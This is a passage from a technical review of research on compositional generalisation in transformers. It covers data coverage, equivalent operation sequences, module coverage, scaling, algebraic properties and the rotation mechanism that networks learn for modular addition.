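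The score of 0.01 is good evidence against a unified state. The 0.18 is harder to interpret, because vectors in the same group now also share the token x2, and any network that remembers this token will make them somewhat similar.

A likely reason for the difficulty at 50,000 examples is that the two-step solution barely reduces how much the network has to learn. In the two-hop task, two tables with 1,750 seen entries each cover all 61,000 eligible inputs. In the non-tree task, the second table has an entry for every combination of b, x2 and x3, which makes 125,000 entries, as many as there are possible inputs. A shortage of evidence for each swap can hardly be the cause, because two fragments with the same b and x2 would share roughly 23 third tokens in training, and the two-hop task needed only a few shared contexts.

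Chang and colleagues suggest that path ambiguity may partly explain why large language models have trouble with complex planning, in which one variable often affects the outcome in several ways. They did not test a language model on planning. The result may also not extend to real planning problems because these usually have compact rules for the second step, and a network has much more to gain from learning such a rule than from learning a random table.

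### Writing out the intermediate steps

Chain-of-thought training removes much of the extra data requirement. Chang and colleagues changed the two-hop target from t to b followed by t, and extended the targets of the longer tasks in the same way. The exponent fell from 2.26 to 2.09 for the two-hop task and from 2.58 to 1.76 for the three-hop task. A five-hop task had an exponent of 1.80.

The counting argument explains why the number of hops matters so little here. When the steps are written out, two fragments that lead to the same state produce the same token, and the second step can start from that token, so the network doesn't have to learn from shared contexts that the fragments are equivalent. Each step becomes an ordinary lookup, and the network only has to see each table entry once. The data required should therefore grow roughly as n², with a logarithmic factor, for any number of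 hops. Chang and colleagues describe this as flattening a multi-hop task into a sequence of single-hop ones.

Exponents of 1.76 and 1.80 are lower than this argument allows, at least if the test uses all the entries marked as seen. Each example shows only one entry of each table, and the number of entries grows as n², so exponents below 2 can't hold as the token set keeps growing. They probably reflect the narrow range of 50 to 200 tokens.

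The improvement also requires more information in the training data. Every example now includes the intermediate states, which a network trained only on answers has to infer, so someone must know those states to write the examples.

Path ambiguity remained a problem even with chain-of-thought training, which raised accuracy on the non-tree task but still left errors under conditions that gave perfect accuracy on the two-hop task. After the network writes b, the correct answer depends only on b, x2 and x3, so a network that learned to ignore x1 at this step would get every in-distribution input right. Chang and colleagues suspect that the training data give too little evidence that x1 can be ignored, because two pairs with the same b lead to the same second-step output only when they also share x2.

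They support this with the cosine gap, measured at the position of the written state. For the two-hop task, grouping by b and x2 gave about the same score as grouping by b alone. For the non-tree task, including x2 clearly raised the score at every layer. They take this increase as a sign that the network has no separate representation of the state. But the network has to produce the answer from this position, and the answer depends on x2, so even a perfect solution would bring information about x2 there.

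### How far the results reach

All of these measurements come from one research group and use synthetic tasks of fixed length. Chang and colleagues chose such tasks so that knowledge of words or subjects could not help the networks. They leave natural data, inputs of varying length and models that do not generate text from left to right to future work.

Rare combinations in real text provide few shared contexts, which might explain why language models handle them poorly even when they occur in the training data. The three-hop exponents might also help explain a 2025 finding by Yuekun Yao and colleagues that the data needed for multi-hop questions in natural language rises steeply with the number of hops. Both explanations are conjectures for now, because nobody can compute the coverage of a corpus of ordinary text with the current definitions.

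*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that networks can reach high accuracy on long chains by a shortcut, because the last few relations in a question may almost determine the answer. This is a reason for caution about high accuracy on random tables with many steps.

Random tables have this weakness because they can map two different states to the same output, and states that have merged never separate. In the three-hop task with 50 tokens, fixing x3 and x4 leaves only about 23 possible answers. With ten hops, fixing every input after the first step would leave about nine. The effect is small for the short chains that Chang and colleagues studied, but it would make longer chains look easier than they are. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* avoids it by making each of its 10 relations a random permutation of 200 entities, so no relation maps two entities to the same one.

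Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) point out another limit in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. Chang and colleagues test new inputs to a fixed task, in which the same operations always occur in the same order, whereas Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues change the order of the operations.

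## Unseen sequences of operations: module coverage and equivalent programs

A request such as "sort, then filter" can be new to a network because the string is new or because training never included that order of operations. Pruthi and colleagues studied unseen orders of operations, using prompts that list the operations in order, followed by the string to transform. They found that success depends heavily on composition equivalence and module coverage, two properties of the split between training and test chains of operations ("module" is their word for an operation).

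### Composition equivalence

Two different sequences of operations F and F′ are composition equivalent over a set of inputs S when F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S.

Suppose "sort" puts a string's letters in alphabetical order, "mode" returns the most common letter, and "filter" keeps only the vowels. "Sort, then mode" and "mode, then sort" are equivalent on every string, because rearranging letters doesn't change which one is most common. "Filter, then mode" and "mode, then filter" are equivalent on only some strings. Both turn "banana" into "a". But "filter, then mode" turns "pepper" into "e", while "mode, then filter" returns an empty string, because the most common letter, "p", is not a vowel.

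A network that has learned "sort, then mode" as a single function could answer "mode, then sort" without carrying out two steps, because both sequences compute the same function. Pruthi and colleagues therefore measure the degree of shared equivalence, the fraction of test sequences that have at least one equivalent sequence in training.

### Module coverage

Module coverage is the extent to which operations occur in the same positions, and next to the same neighbours, in training and in testing. It differs from the k-coverage of Chang and colleagues, which is a set of inputs. Pruthi and colleagues measure the mismatch in positions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the positions j:

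D_pos = average over j of Σ P_test(operation at j) · ln[P_test(operation at j) / P_train(operation at j)]

The sum is over the operations. The result is 0 when the two distributions match and infinite when an operation appears during testing in a position it never occupied in training.

A small example uses three more of their operations. "Shift" replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, "concatenate" appends a second string, and "union" lists the distinct letters of two strings.

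| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences | sort–filter, sort–mode, sort–union, shift–concatenate | shift–filter, shift–mode, shift–union, sort–concatenate |
| First operation | sort ¾, shift ¼ | sort ¼, shift ¾ |
| Second operation | each of the four ¼ | each of the four ¼ |

The first position contributes ¾ ln 3 + ¼ ln ⅓ = 0.55 and the second contributes 0, so D_pos is about 0.27. A companion measure, D_pair, compares the distributions of adjacent pairs. It is not very informative for two-step sequences, because every new sequence is also a new pair.

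### Letter codes and string functions

Pruthi and colleagues compared two sets of six operations: the string functions above and a set of random bijections, which are one-to-one codes that replace each letter with a fixed, randomly chosen other letter. Chaining these codes in a different order almost always gives a different code, and no two sequences were equivalent in a check on 1,000 strings.

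The experiments used small three-layer transformers trained on 100,000 examples. Direct models output only the final string, while step-by-step models also wrote out the result of each operation. Each sequence had two to six operations, chosen from a set of six without repeats, so there are 720 sequences of length six. The basic test held out a random 20% of the sequences and counted an answer as correct only if the whole output matched. Some runs padded the sequences with an identity operation, which returns its input unchanged. Padding creates equivalent sequences, because moving the identity to a different place doesn't change the result.

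| Operations | Direct models | Step-by-step models |
|---|---|---|
| Letter codes | 0% at every length | near perfect |
| Letter codes with identity | near perfect | near perfect |
| String functions | substantial, especially at lengths 4 to 6 | near perfect |
| String functions with identity | near perfect | near perfect |

The direct models scored 90–100% on new strings for the codes' training sequences, so they had learned those sequences well. Networks with 12 layers showed the same pattern.

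The 0% score is more informative about the network than the chance-level scores on unseen entries of random tables, because here the training data determine the answer. Suppose code A turns "h" into "q" and code C turns "m" into "q". Then "A, then D" applied to "h" gives the same letter as "C, then D" applied to "m", whatever code D is. A learner that noticed this agreement could answer "A, then B" for "h" by looking up "C, then B" for "m". The agreement could not be accidental, because a one-to-one code never sends two different letters to the same output.

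If we follow one letter at a time, this is the two-hop task again, and an ideal pattern matcher would solve it. Literal k-coverage would not include the unseen sequences, because it also requires the other five letters of the string to match, and in random strings they seldom do. The networks had evidently learned to ignore those letters on the training sequences, but they still did not make the swap on new sequences.

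Weak evidence may be part of the reason, since two-step sequences give a learner at most three shared contexts in which to compare "A" and "C". The training runs were also fairly short, at about 20,000 weight updates over 100 epochs, so longer training might still produce late generalisation, as in grokking.

### How accuracy rises with shared equivalents

To vary the overlap, Pruthi and colleagues grouped the 720 six-step string programs into classes. They ran every pair of programs on 1,000 strings and linked two programs if their outputs matched on at least 1% of the strings. Each connected group became a class, giving 14 in total. They then split the programs into two halves that shared no classes, and swapped programs between the halves to increase the overlap.

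The direct models' accuracy was 0.4% with no sharing, 10% at 50%, 45% at 70% and 78% at full sharing. Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained Google model, showed the same rise after fine-tuning on these tasks.

The slow start is puzzling because, if the unshared programs contribute almost nothing, accuracy on the shared ones must have been only about 20% at the halfway point. Pruthi and colleagues found that networks do badly on classes with few members. In a separate experiment with letter codes and the identity, a network had to see four or five of the seven equivalent sequences in a class before it could handle the rest. The slow start would make sense if the small classes were shared first.

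A 1% match is a very loose standard for calling two programs equivalent, so Pruthi and colleagues repeated the experiment with stricter thresholds:

| Outputs that must match | Accuracy with 0% sharing | Accuracy with 100% sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

Accuracy at full sharing is 70% here for the 1% threshold, against 78% in the other run, so differences of several points mean little.

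Networks could have reached the scores in the 0% sharing column by imitating training programs. The 84% score at the strictest threshold does not show that they handle new functions well, because a test program there can still match a training program on up to 95% of inputs. A network that answered each test program by imitating the most similar training program could score at most the threshold, and the scores stay below this limit in every row except the first. The score in that row is three percentage points above the limit, which a network could achieve by imitating different programs for different strings. A network that carried out the steps would score highly in every row.

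### Equivalent programs in real code

Pruthi and colleagues also tested a large pretrained model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, on a LiveCodeBench task in which the model reads code and predicts its output. The code comes from solutions to problems on programming websites, so several differently written programs solve the same problem and are therefore equivalent.

They chose nine functions with six implementations each and did three fine-tuning runs, leaking none, five or all nine of the functions. For each leaked function, they added four of its six implementations to the training pool, keeping the total amount of training data the same across runs. Accuracy on these functions rose substantially with leakage, but only slightly when fine-tuning included none of them. The pattern held when they replaced the function names with random strings, so the model was not simply linking a name to its outputs.

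The model did well on one function, distanceTraveled, only if training included other implementations of it. On another, minLength, it improved without them, possibly because the training pool contained similar functions under other names.

The result shows that a benchmark of "unseen" programs can overstate a model's ability to execute code. It is weaker evidence about mechanism, because the 100,000 training examples also gave the model a lot of direct practice at the leaked functions. Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence is the only cause, since real implementations use different libraries and nobody controlled their length or structure.

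### The "explosion" of unseen compositions

An earlier study seems much more optimistic. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on chains of five letter codes. Each position had its own four codes plus the identity, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains. After training on about 30 to 100 of them, the networks handled nearly all 3,125. Ramesh and colleagues called this an explosion of capabilities.

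The networks in that experiment wrote out their intermediate results. Pruthi and colleagues also found that step-by-step models do very well on new sequences, which does not contradict the main result. In the 2023 study, models that gave the answer directly did much worse, and did not generalise to all the chains even after training on 2,000 of them.

Lack of evidence can't explain this failure. Two pairs of first code and letter that lead to the same intermediate letter can each precede 625 combinations of later codes. For about 41% of these combinations, both versions are in training, so the two pairs share roughly 256 contexts. Chang and colleagues' networks learned random tables from far less evidence.

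Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from the order of the layers. A network that computes F in an early layer and G in a later one can do "F, then G" in a single pass, but "G, then F" requires a second copy of F in a layer after G.

Pruthi and colleagues give two reasons why the direct models' accuracy in 2023 was limited but not near zero. The reported figure includes the sequences used in training, and identity padding creates equivalent sequences. The first reason is plausible because a network that memorised 2,000 of the 3,125 chains and guessed the letters in the rest from ten possibilities would get about 68% of letters right.

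The second reason doesn't seem to fit, at least for the 2023 version. Each position had its own codes, so moving the identity to another position changes which codes apply, and nearly all 3,125 chains compute different functions. In another of the 2023 experiments, every position offered the same codes, and many chains were equivalent. Ramesh and colleagues note that only 1,365 of the 3,125 were distinct, but that experiment used step-by-step models.

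Another result in the 2023 paper is hard to reconcile with Pruthi and colleagues' conclusion that direct models fail on any new end-to-end function. Ramesh and colleagues combined 25 letter codes with 25 permutations of the letters' positions, and a direct model trained on 250 of the 625 combinations generalised to all of them. Imitating a similar combination would not have been enough, because different combinations compute different functions, and two of them will rarely agree on more than a tenth of all strings.

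Ramesh and colleagues think this worked because a code replaces the letters while a permutation only reorders them. The two operations also give the same result in either order, so the network doesn't need a copy of each at several depths. Direct models can therefore learn some new functions, though apparently not chains of codes whose order matters.

### When operations appear in unfamiliar positions

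Networks that write out their steps still do worse when module coverage is poor. Pruthi and colleagues made some operations more common at certain positions in training and others more common at those positions in testing. As they gradually increased this bias, accuracy fell steadily, both for models that answer directly and for models that write out the steps.

The bias also reduced the number of distinct sequences, from 360 to 50 at its strongest, which could have caused the decline by itself. To test this, Pruthi and colleagues trained control networks on equally few sequences without the bias. With string functions, some of the decline came from having fewer sequences, but a significant effect of position remained. With letter codes, nearly all of the decline came from position.

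Sequence length matters for a related reason. Pruthi and colleagues trained step-by-step models on sequences of one length and tested them on another, padding with the identity operation to equalise the lengths. The models did well only near the training length. Padding changes how often each operation occurs at each position.

Equivalent programs also cause a problem for models that work step by step. On string functions, these models sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate steps, which suggests they used a shortcut. On letter codes without equivalent programs, accuracy on the intermediate steps was identical to accuracy on the final answer.

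Ramesh and colleagues' experiments include an extreme case of poor coverage. Their 21 operations could form about 4 million chains if any operation could occupy any position. Networks that had seen each operation's code in only one position did not generalise to codes in other positions, and adding 100 chains with codes in new positions to the training data helped only partly. Networks trained on the 21 operations one at a time did not learn to chain them at all.

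### Other conditions on the training combinations

Module coverage is one of several attempts to state which combinations a training set must contain. Keysers and colleagues proposed compound divergence in 2020. It measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the frequencies of combinations of basic units differ between the training and test sets. On CFQ, their data set of questions about a knowledge base, accuracy fell sharply as compound divergence rose, and they took the measure to capture the core difficulty of compositional generalisation.

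Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found instead that accuracy on variants of SCAN rose with compound divergence, with correlations of about 0.9. They kept the test set fixed and raised the divergence by adding new kinds of words and structures to the training set, whereas in the CFQ experiments a higher divergence mostly meant less familiar test items. A higher divergence can therefore reflect either a harder test or a richer training set, and the measure does not distinguish between them.

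Moisio and colleagues propose type diversity instead, which is the number of different constructions in the training data that can build a given type of phrase. For example, the noun phrases "a cat", "a lazy cat" and "a cat that slept" use three different constructions. They trained small transformers to translate English sentences into logical formulas, using the COGS data set. In training, noun phrases with a prepositional phrase occurred only as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". In the test, they occurred as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned".

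| Training set (each row adds to the one above) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original constructions, with 60% more sentences | 1.7% |
| Participles in subjects ("a dog eating a bone") | 6.2% |
| Participles in objects too | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented noun-phrase constructions | 92.4% |

The extra sentences alone had no effect. The tenses add no constructions for noun phrases, and the gain from them was well within the variation between runs.

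This test has infinite divergence by the position-wise measure because the construction never occupies the subject position in training. The networks still succeeded once enough similar constructions had appeared in both positions. Networks can therefore handle a construction in an unfamiliar position if other members of the same category appear there in training. On SLOG, a harder data set with more varied sentences, added diversity and changes to the output format together raised average accuracy only from 27.7% to 47.7%. Accuracy on relative clauses in subjects was just 1.8% with the added noun-phrase diversity.

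In 2024, Schug and colleagues introduced a more mathematical condition, connected support, for networks that combine modules by adding them. As Redhardt, Akram and Schug describe it in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025), every module must appear somewhere in training, and no group of modules may appear only in isolation from the others.

A simple sum shows why the second requirement matters. Suppose the answer is one number for a colour plus one number for a shape. If training contains only red circles and blue squares, their totals don't determine the total for a blue circle, since many different colour and shape values fit the data. If we add red squares, the missing total follows:

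blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square

Redhardt and colleagues confirmed that breaking either requirement hurts network performance in practice. They also found that accuracy fell when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were very common.

The letter codes satisfy an analogous condition, since "A, then D", "C, then D" and "C, then B" together determine the unseen chain "A, then B". The direct models still failed, so generalising also requires a learner that can work out the answer from the training data.

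Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, analysed this for kernel models, a simplified approximation of neural networks in which the internal features stay fixed and only the final readout learns. They assumed compositionally structured inputs, in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. They proved that such a model can only add up values for the components and for the combinations of components it saw in training. With two components, its answer to a new combination must have the form

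f(z1, z2) = f1(z1) + f2(z2)

Such a model can learn to add the values of two unfamiliar pairings of digits, but it cannot learn that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C.

Even on sums, the model partly memorises the training combinations, which shrinks its answers to new ones. In one family of tasks, the shrinkage factor is

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of values of each component that appear in training with every value of the other components, and S (at most 0.5) measures how strongly the model represents single components as opposed to whole combinations. With S = 0.4, answers shrink to 67% of their correct size when p = 1 and to 89% when p = 4. Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar shrinkage in image networks trained to add the values of pictured objects.

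Their analysis may explain the failure on letter codes. The output of "A, then B" depends jointly on both codes and the letter, and in general it isn't the sum of a part for A and a part for B. But the same argument would rule out combining a code with a permutation, which Ramesh and colleagues' transformers learned to do, so trained transformers are evidently not confined to what kernel models can do.

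### Does scale solve the problem?

Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks generalise better to new combinations. This appears to conflict with Chang and colleagues' experiments, in which network size barely affected the data exponents.

The claims concern different quantities. An exponent measures how quickly the data requirement grows, not how much data a network needs for any one token set. A larger network could need half as much data for every token set and still have the same exponent. Redhardt and colleagues instead held the training distribution fixed and measured how well networks of different sizes performed on unseen tasks.

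The two groups largely agree on how much training data is needed. Redhardt and colleagues found that the number of training tasks required grows more slowly than the number of possible tasks. This is also true of random tables.

The tasks also differ in a way that favours larger networks only in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments. They built each task by choosing a few modules, each a matrix of numbers, and adding them together to form a small network that the trained network had to imitate. The order of the modules doesn't matter, and no intermediate result passes from one to the next. They trained multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks without attention, and proved that such a network can approximate all the tasks with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules. They did not prove that training finds this solution. A random two-hop table has no such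 compact rule beyond its two-step structure, so a larger network has no further regularity to learn.

"Scaling data" is also ambiguous, because it can mean adding distinct combinations or adding examples. Redhardt and colleagues trained on more distinct combinations, with a constant supply of fresh inputs for each. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the number of combinations from the number of examples. They trained image networks to recognise pairs of attributes such as colour and shape, and tested them on unseen pairs. They call the unseen pairs out-of-distribution, but each attribute had appeared in training, so the pairs would count as in-distribution under the definition used in the random-table experiments.

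When each attribute had three values and each value appeared in only one pairing, quadrupling the number of images barely helped, and accuracy on new pairs remained 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. This training set violates connected support because each colour always comes with the same shape, so more images of the same pairs cannot show which of the two matters. When training covered more than three quarters of all pairs, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most data sets. Large pretrained vision models, including OpenAI's CLIP, did better than networks trained from scratch but still improved as the variety of pairs increased.

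Older evidence from language only partly fits this picture. *-CFQ* (2020), which extended the CFQ data set to study scaling, reports that tests of new combinations remained hard at every training set size, although more data kept helping.

Redhardt and colleagues seem to have softened their claim. They titled the first version of their paper, from July 2025, *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, and by October they had changed "leads" to "can lead". They stress that success requires a training distribution that covers the space of tasks well enough.

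Scale has so far helped most where modules add together and training connects them. There is little evidence that it helps networks chain operations in a single pass. Pruthi and colleagues' direct models did no better on letter codes with 12 layers than with three, but that is a small increase by current standards. Repeating Redhardt and colleagues' comparison of network sizes on chained letter codes would be a stronger test.

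## Algebraic properties: commutativity, associativity, identity, inverses and irrelevant inputs

Many useful functions have algebraic properties, which random tables lack. Addition is commutative, for example, so someone who knows that 17 + 25 = 42 also knows 25 + 17 without having seen it. A network that learns such a property can answer correctly on inputs outside coverage. Chang and colleagues also list the group structure of modular arithmetic as a property a network could exploit.

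### How much each property saves

Addition modulo 4, in which sums start again from 0 after 3, shows most of the properties in 16 cells:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The table is symmetric across its diagonal because a + b = b + a (commutativity). The row and column for 0 repeat the headings because adding 0 changes nothing (0 is the identity). Each row contains exactly one 0 because every number has an inverse that cancels it, as 3 cancels 1. Associativity means that grouping does not change the result, so (1 + 2) + 3 and 1 + (2 + 3) both give 2. A set with an associative operation, an identity and an inverse for every element is called a group, and the integers modulo any positive number form one under addition.

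An irrelevant input produces a different kind of regularity. If a function returns its first input and ignores the second, every entry in a given row of its table is the same number.

With 50 tokens, a function table has 2,500 cells. A learner that knows a property holds needs to learn only some of them:

| Property of the operation ∘ | What it says | Cells left to learn |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2,500 |
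| Identity e | x ∘ e = e ∘ x = x | 2,401 |
| Inverses, in a group | no answer occurs twice in a row or column | 2,401 |
| Commutativity | x ∘ y = y ∘ x | 1,275 |
| Irrelevant second input | x ∘ y depends only on x | 50 |
| Associativity, if one element generates all the others | (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z) | 50 |

Inverses reduce the number of cells a learner needs to see, because it can fill in the last cell of a row or column from the other 49. Associativity reduces the number most in an operation like addition modulo 50. The 50 cells that add 1 determine the row for 2, because 2 + x = 1 + (1 + x), then the row for 3, and so on.

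### Built in, observed or induced

A network's architecture can force it to respect commutativity. One network in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) adds the vectors for its two inputs before doing anything else, which removes all information about their order. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes this kind of order-free pooling as a way to skip the long memorisation phase before grokking.

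The training data may also have included both orders of every pair. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a lookup table for a commutative operation gives the same answer for x ∘ y and y ∘ x if all its entries are correct.

Learned property-based generalisation requires more than either of these. The network must infer the rule from some pairs and apply it to pairs that appeared in training in only one order. In a two-hop task with a commutative first step, a pattern matcher can learn to substitute (a, b) and (b, a) for each other if both occur in training with the same third tokens. But if (b, a) never occurs, it shares no contexts with any other pair, and only a learner that has inferred commutativity can handle it.

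Kvinge and colleagues tested whether networks learn commutativity by training transformers on addition modulo 100 and leaving out every example that contained one chosen number. They then checked how often the network gave the same answer, right or wrong, to both orders of a pair containing the missing number. The rate stayed above the 1% expected from independent guesses but, unlike the rate for familiar numbers, did not climb during training. They conclude that networks learn some notion of commutativity, though not a robust one.

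Even that may be generous. A transformer's design already makes the two orders look alike, because it uses the same vector for a number in either position, apart from the information about position. The 1% baseline also assumes that guesses are spread evenly over all 100 answers.

The same study found no sign that networks treat the identity as special. None could reliably give x as the answer to x + 0 when the number x was missing from training. But this test is harsh, because training never adjusts the input vector of a missing number. Unless the network reuses its input vectors to produce outputs, nothing links the number's input symbol to its output symbol.

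### Order-independence learned from examples

Chang, Lin and Wu (2024), a different group from the one behind the coverage principle, obtained a much more positive result in *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 from random weights on chains of six symbols joined by an operator, ⊕. Each collection of symbols has a randomly assigned answer, whatever the order of the symbols, so arithmetic can't help. In training, some collections appeared in many orders and others in only one. The test used the unseen orders of the collections that had appeared in only one. They also trained the network on operators for which order matters, so that it wouldn't learn to ignore order everywhere.

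With enough data, accuracy passed 99% on every task. The identity property needed about 1,000 examples per operator, and commutativity needed 10,000 to 20,000. With 3,000 examples, the network fitted all its training data but did poorly on orders it had not seen. Ordinary addition modulo n was no easier than ⊕, which suggested to Chang, Lin and Wu that the network was not calculating with numbers.

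The result shows that networks can learn order-independence from data, but pattern matching may be enough to explain it. In the smallest version, the six symbols other than the identity form 15 pairs, and a chain has five places where neighbours can swap, so there are only 75 swaps to learn. By a rough count, 10,000 training chains include dozens of contexts in which both "3 ⊕ 5" and "5 ⊕ 3" appear at the same place. A series of such swaps can turn the one familiar order of a collection into any other order, so the training patterns cover the test chains. A stricter test would show one pair of symbols in only one order throughout training.

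The identity result is harder to explain by coverage, because coverage only compares inputs of equal length and adding the identity symbol makes the chain longer. A substitution rule like Clark and Eyraud's, which allows fragments of different lengths, could still explain the result by treating "3" and "3 ⊕ identity" as interchangeable.

The two easiest operators return only the leftmost or rightmost symbol and ignore the other five. Pattern matching can also handle irrelevant inputs. If a position never affects the answer, tokens that occur there in shared contexts become functionally equivalent. Learning that the position is irrelevant helps further only with tokens that never occurred there in training.

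*Assign and Add* (2026) tested commutativity in sums where a letter can stand for a number. After training on b = 17 and 14 + b, a small model answered the unseen order b + 14 with 31, and it got 99.6% of such cases right. Models of this kind also learned to add unseen pairs of numbers once they had trained on about a quarter of all pairs, so they may have computed the sum without using the order seen in training.

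### Modular addition as rotation

The best-understood example of a learned property comes from modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. The model soon fitted the training pairs but took about 10,000 epochs to answer nearly all the held-out pairs correctly.

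Pattern matching cannot produce this result. Adding the same number to two different numbers never gives the same sum, so no two fragments are functionally equivalent, and coverage is just the training set for every k. Commutativity isn't enough either. The reverse of a held-out pair is in the training set only about 30% of the time, so a network that memorised the training pairs and swapped their order would fail on most held-out pairs.

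Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and concluded that the network adds by rotation:

1. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the angle as cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. It combines the two numbers using the trigonometric identities
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
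3. For each possible answer c, it computes the score
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc),
   which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all the others.
4. It adds the scores from several frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

A clock face works the same way with 12 numbers and k = 1. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240 degrees and 6 becomes 180. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, because angles repeat every 360 degrees.

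With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. The transformer used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer totals 5 and this wrong answer about 1.4.

Several measurements support the account. Sums of cosines of the predicted form explain 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it. The rotation mechanism developed gradually, while the network still answered mostly from memorised pairs. The sudden rise in test accuracy came later, when weight decay removed the memorised part.

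Rotations automatically commute and have an identity and inverses, so the network does not need a separate rule for each property. This would explain why Kvinge and colleagues found that accuracy on sums with the identity rose along with overall accuracy.

### What later work confirmed and corrected

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found the circular arrangement of numbers and calls it a robust regularity. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric addition in a network that answers by generating images.

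The idea also extends to multiplication. An earlier study had found no clear pattern in the frequencies of networks trained to multiply, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds one after renumbering the inputs by their discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, we can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵ = 5.

Researchers disagreed more about how networks combine the two angles. According to *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), many similar networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding the angles. On a clock, 8 + 6 and 2 + 12 both equal 14, which is 2 o'clock. But the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, while the midpoint between 2 and 12 lies in the direction of 1. Later layers must therefore treat opposite directions as the same answer. If the two numbers are opposite each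 other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction, so the network must use other frequencies to determine the answer.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues re-examined networks published with that study and found the same disc-shaped arrangement in both supposed types. The disc matches the averaging method, and two dimensions account for more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the separate "clock" circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. This need not contradict the measurements by Nanda and colleagues, who read the angle of the sum from the neurons' outputs, because the disc describes the neurons' inputs.

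*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes all these networks as using one approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, any number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer down to a loose group of candidates, and the groups from several frequencies overlap at one number. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of n, and networks with one to four layers fitted this well. The exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no learned input vectors, which used all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies.

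These results come from small networks trained on one synthetic operation. They show that a network can infer the structure of a whole function and answer correctly on inputs far outside the patterns covered in training.

### In-context algebra: symbols without fixed meanings

Rotation works only if each symbol always stands for the same number. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues removed this condition in *In-Context Algebra* (2025). They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of up to 200 facts such as "kb = i", in which 16 symbols stood for the elements of small groups. They reassigned the symbols at random for every sequence, so the network had to work out their roles from the facts in that sequence. Some of the groups were dihedral groups, the rotations and reflections of polygons, in which the order of combining two elements can change the result.

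With enough facts, the network was nearly perfect at completing a final fact even when neither that fact nor its mirror image had appeared earlier in the sequence. It did equally well on groups of eight elements that it had not seen in training.

Todd and colleagues proposed five algorithms that could produce such answers and wrote a program for each. The table gives the share of sequences each program could solve, averaged over sequence lengths, and the network's accuracy on 50-fact sequences designed for that algorithm.

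| Algorithm | Example | All sequences | Copying impossible | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | dp = p appeared earlier, so dp = p | 67.9% | – | 100% |
| Commutative copying | pj = l, so jp = l | 12.1% | – | 98% |
| Identity recognition | dc = c shows that d is the identity, so dp = p | 4.2% | 28.7% | 99% |
| Closure-based cancellation | the group is q, r, s; rr = s and rs = q, so rq = r | 2.7% | 39.1% | 97% |
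| Associative composition | gh = y, xg = f and fh = z, so xy = z | 3.6% | 16.9% | 60% |

Together the programs could solve about 90% of all sequences and 85% of those where copying was impossible, compared with 92% and 87% for the network. Todd and colleagues call these shares "coverage", meaning the percentage of sequences that an algorithm could solve, whether or not the network uses it. This is unrelated to k-coverage. Each program was credited only with sequences that the earlier ones could not solve, so its share depends on the order in which the programs ran, with associativity last.

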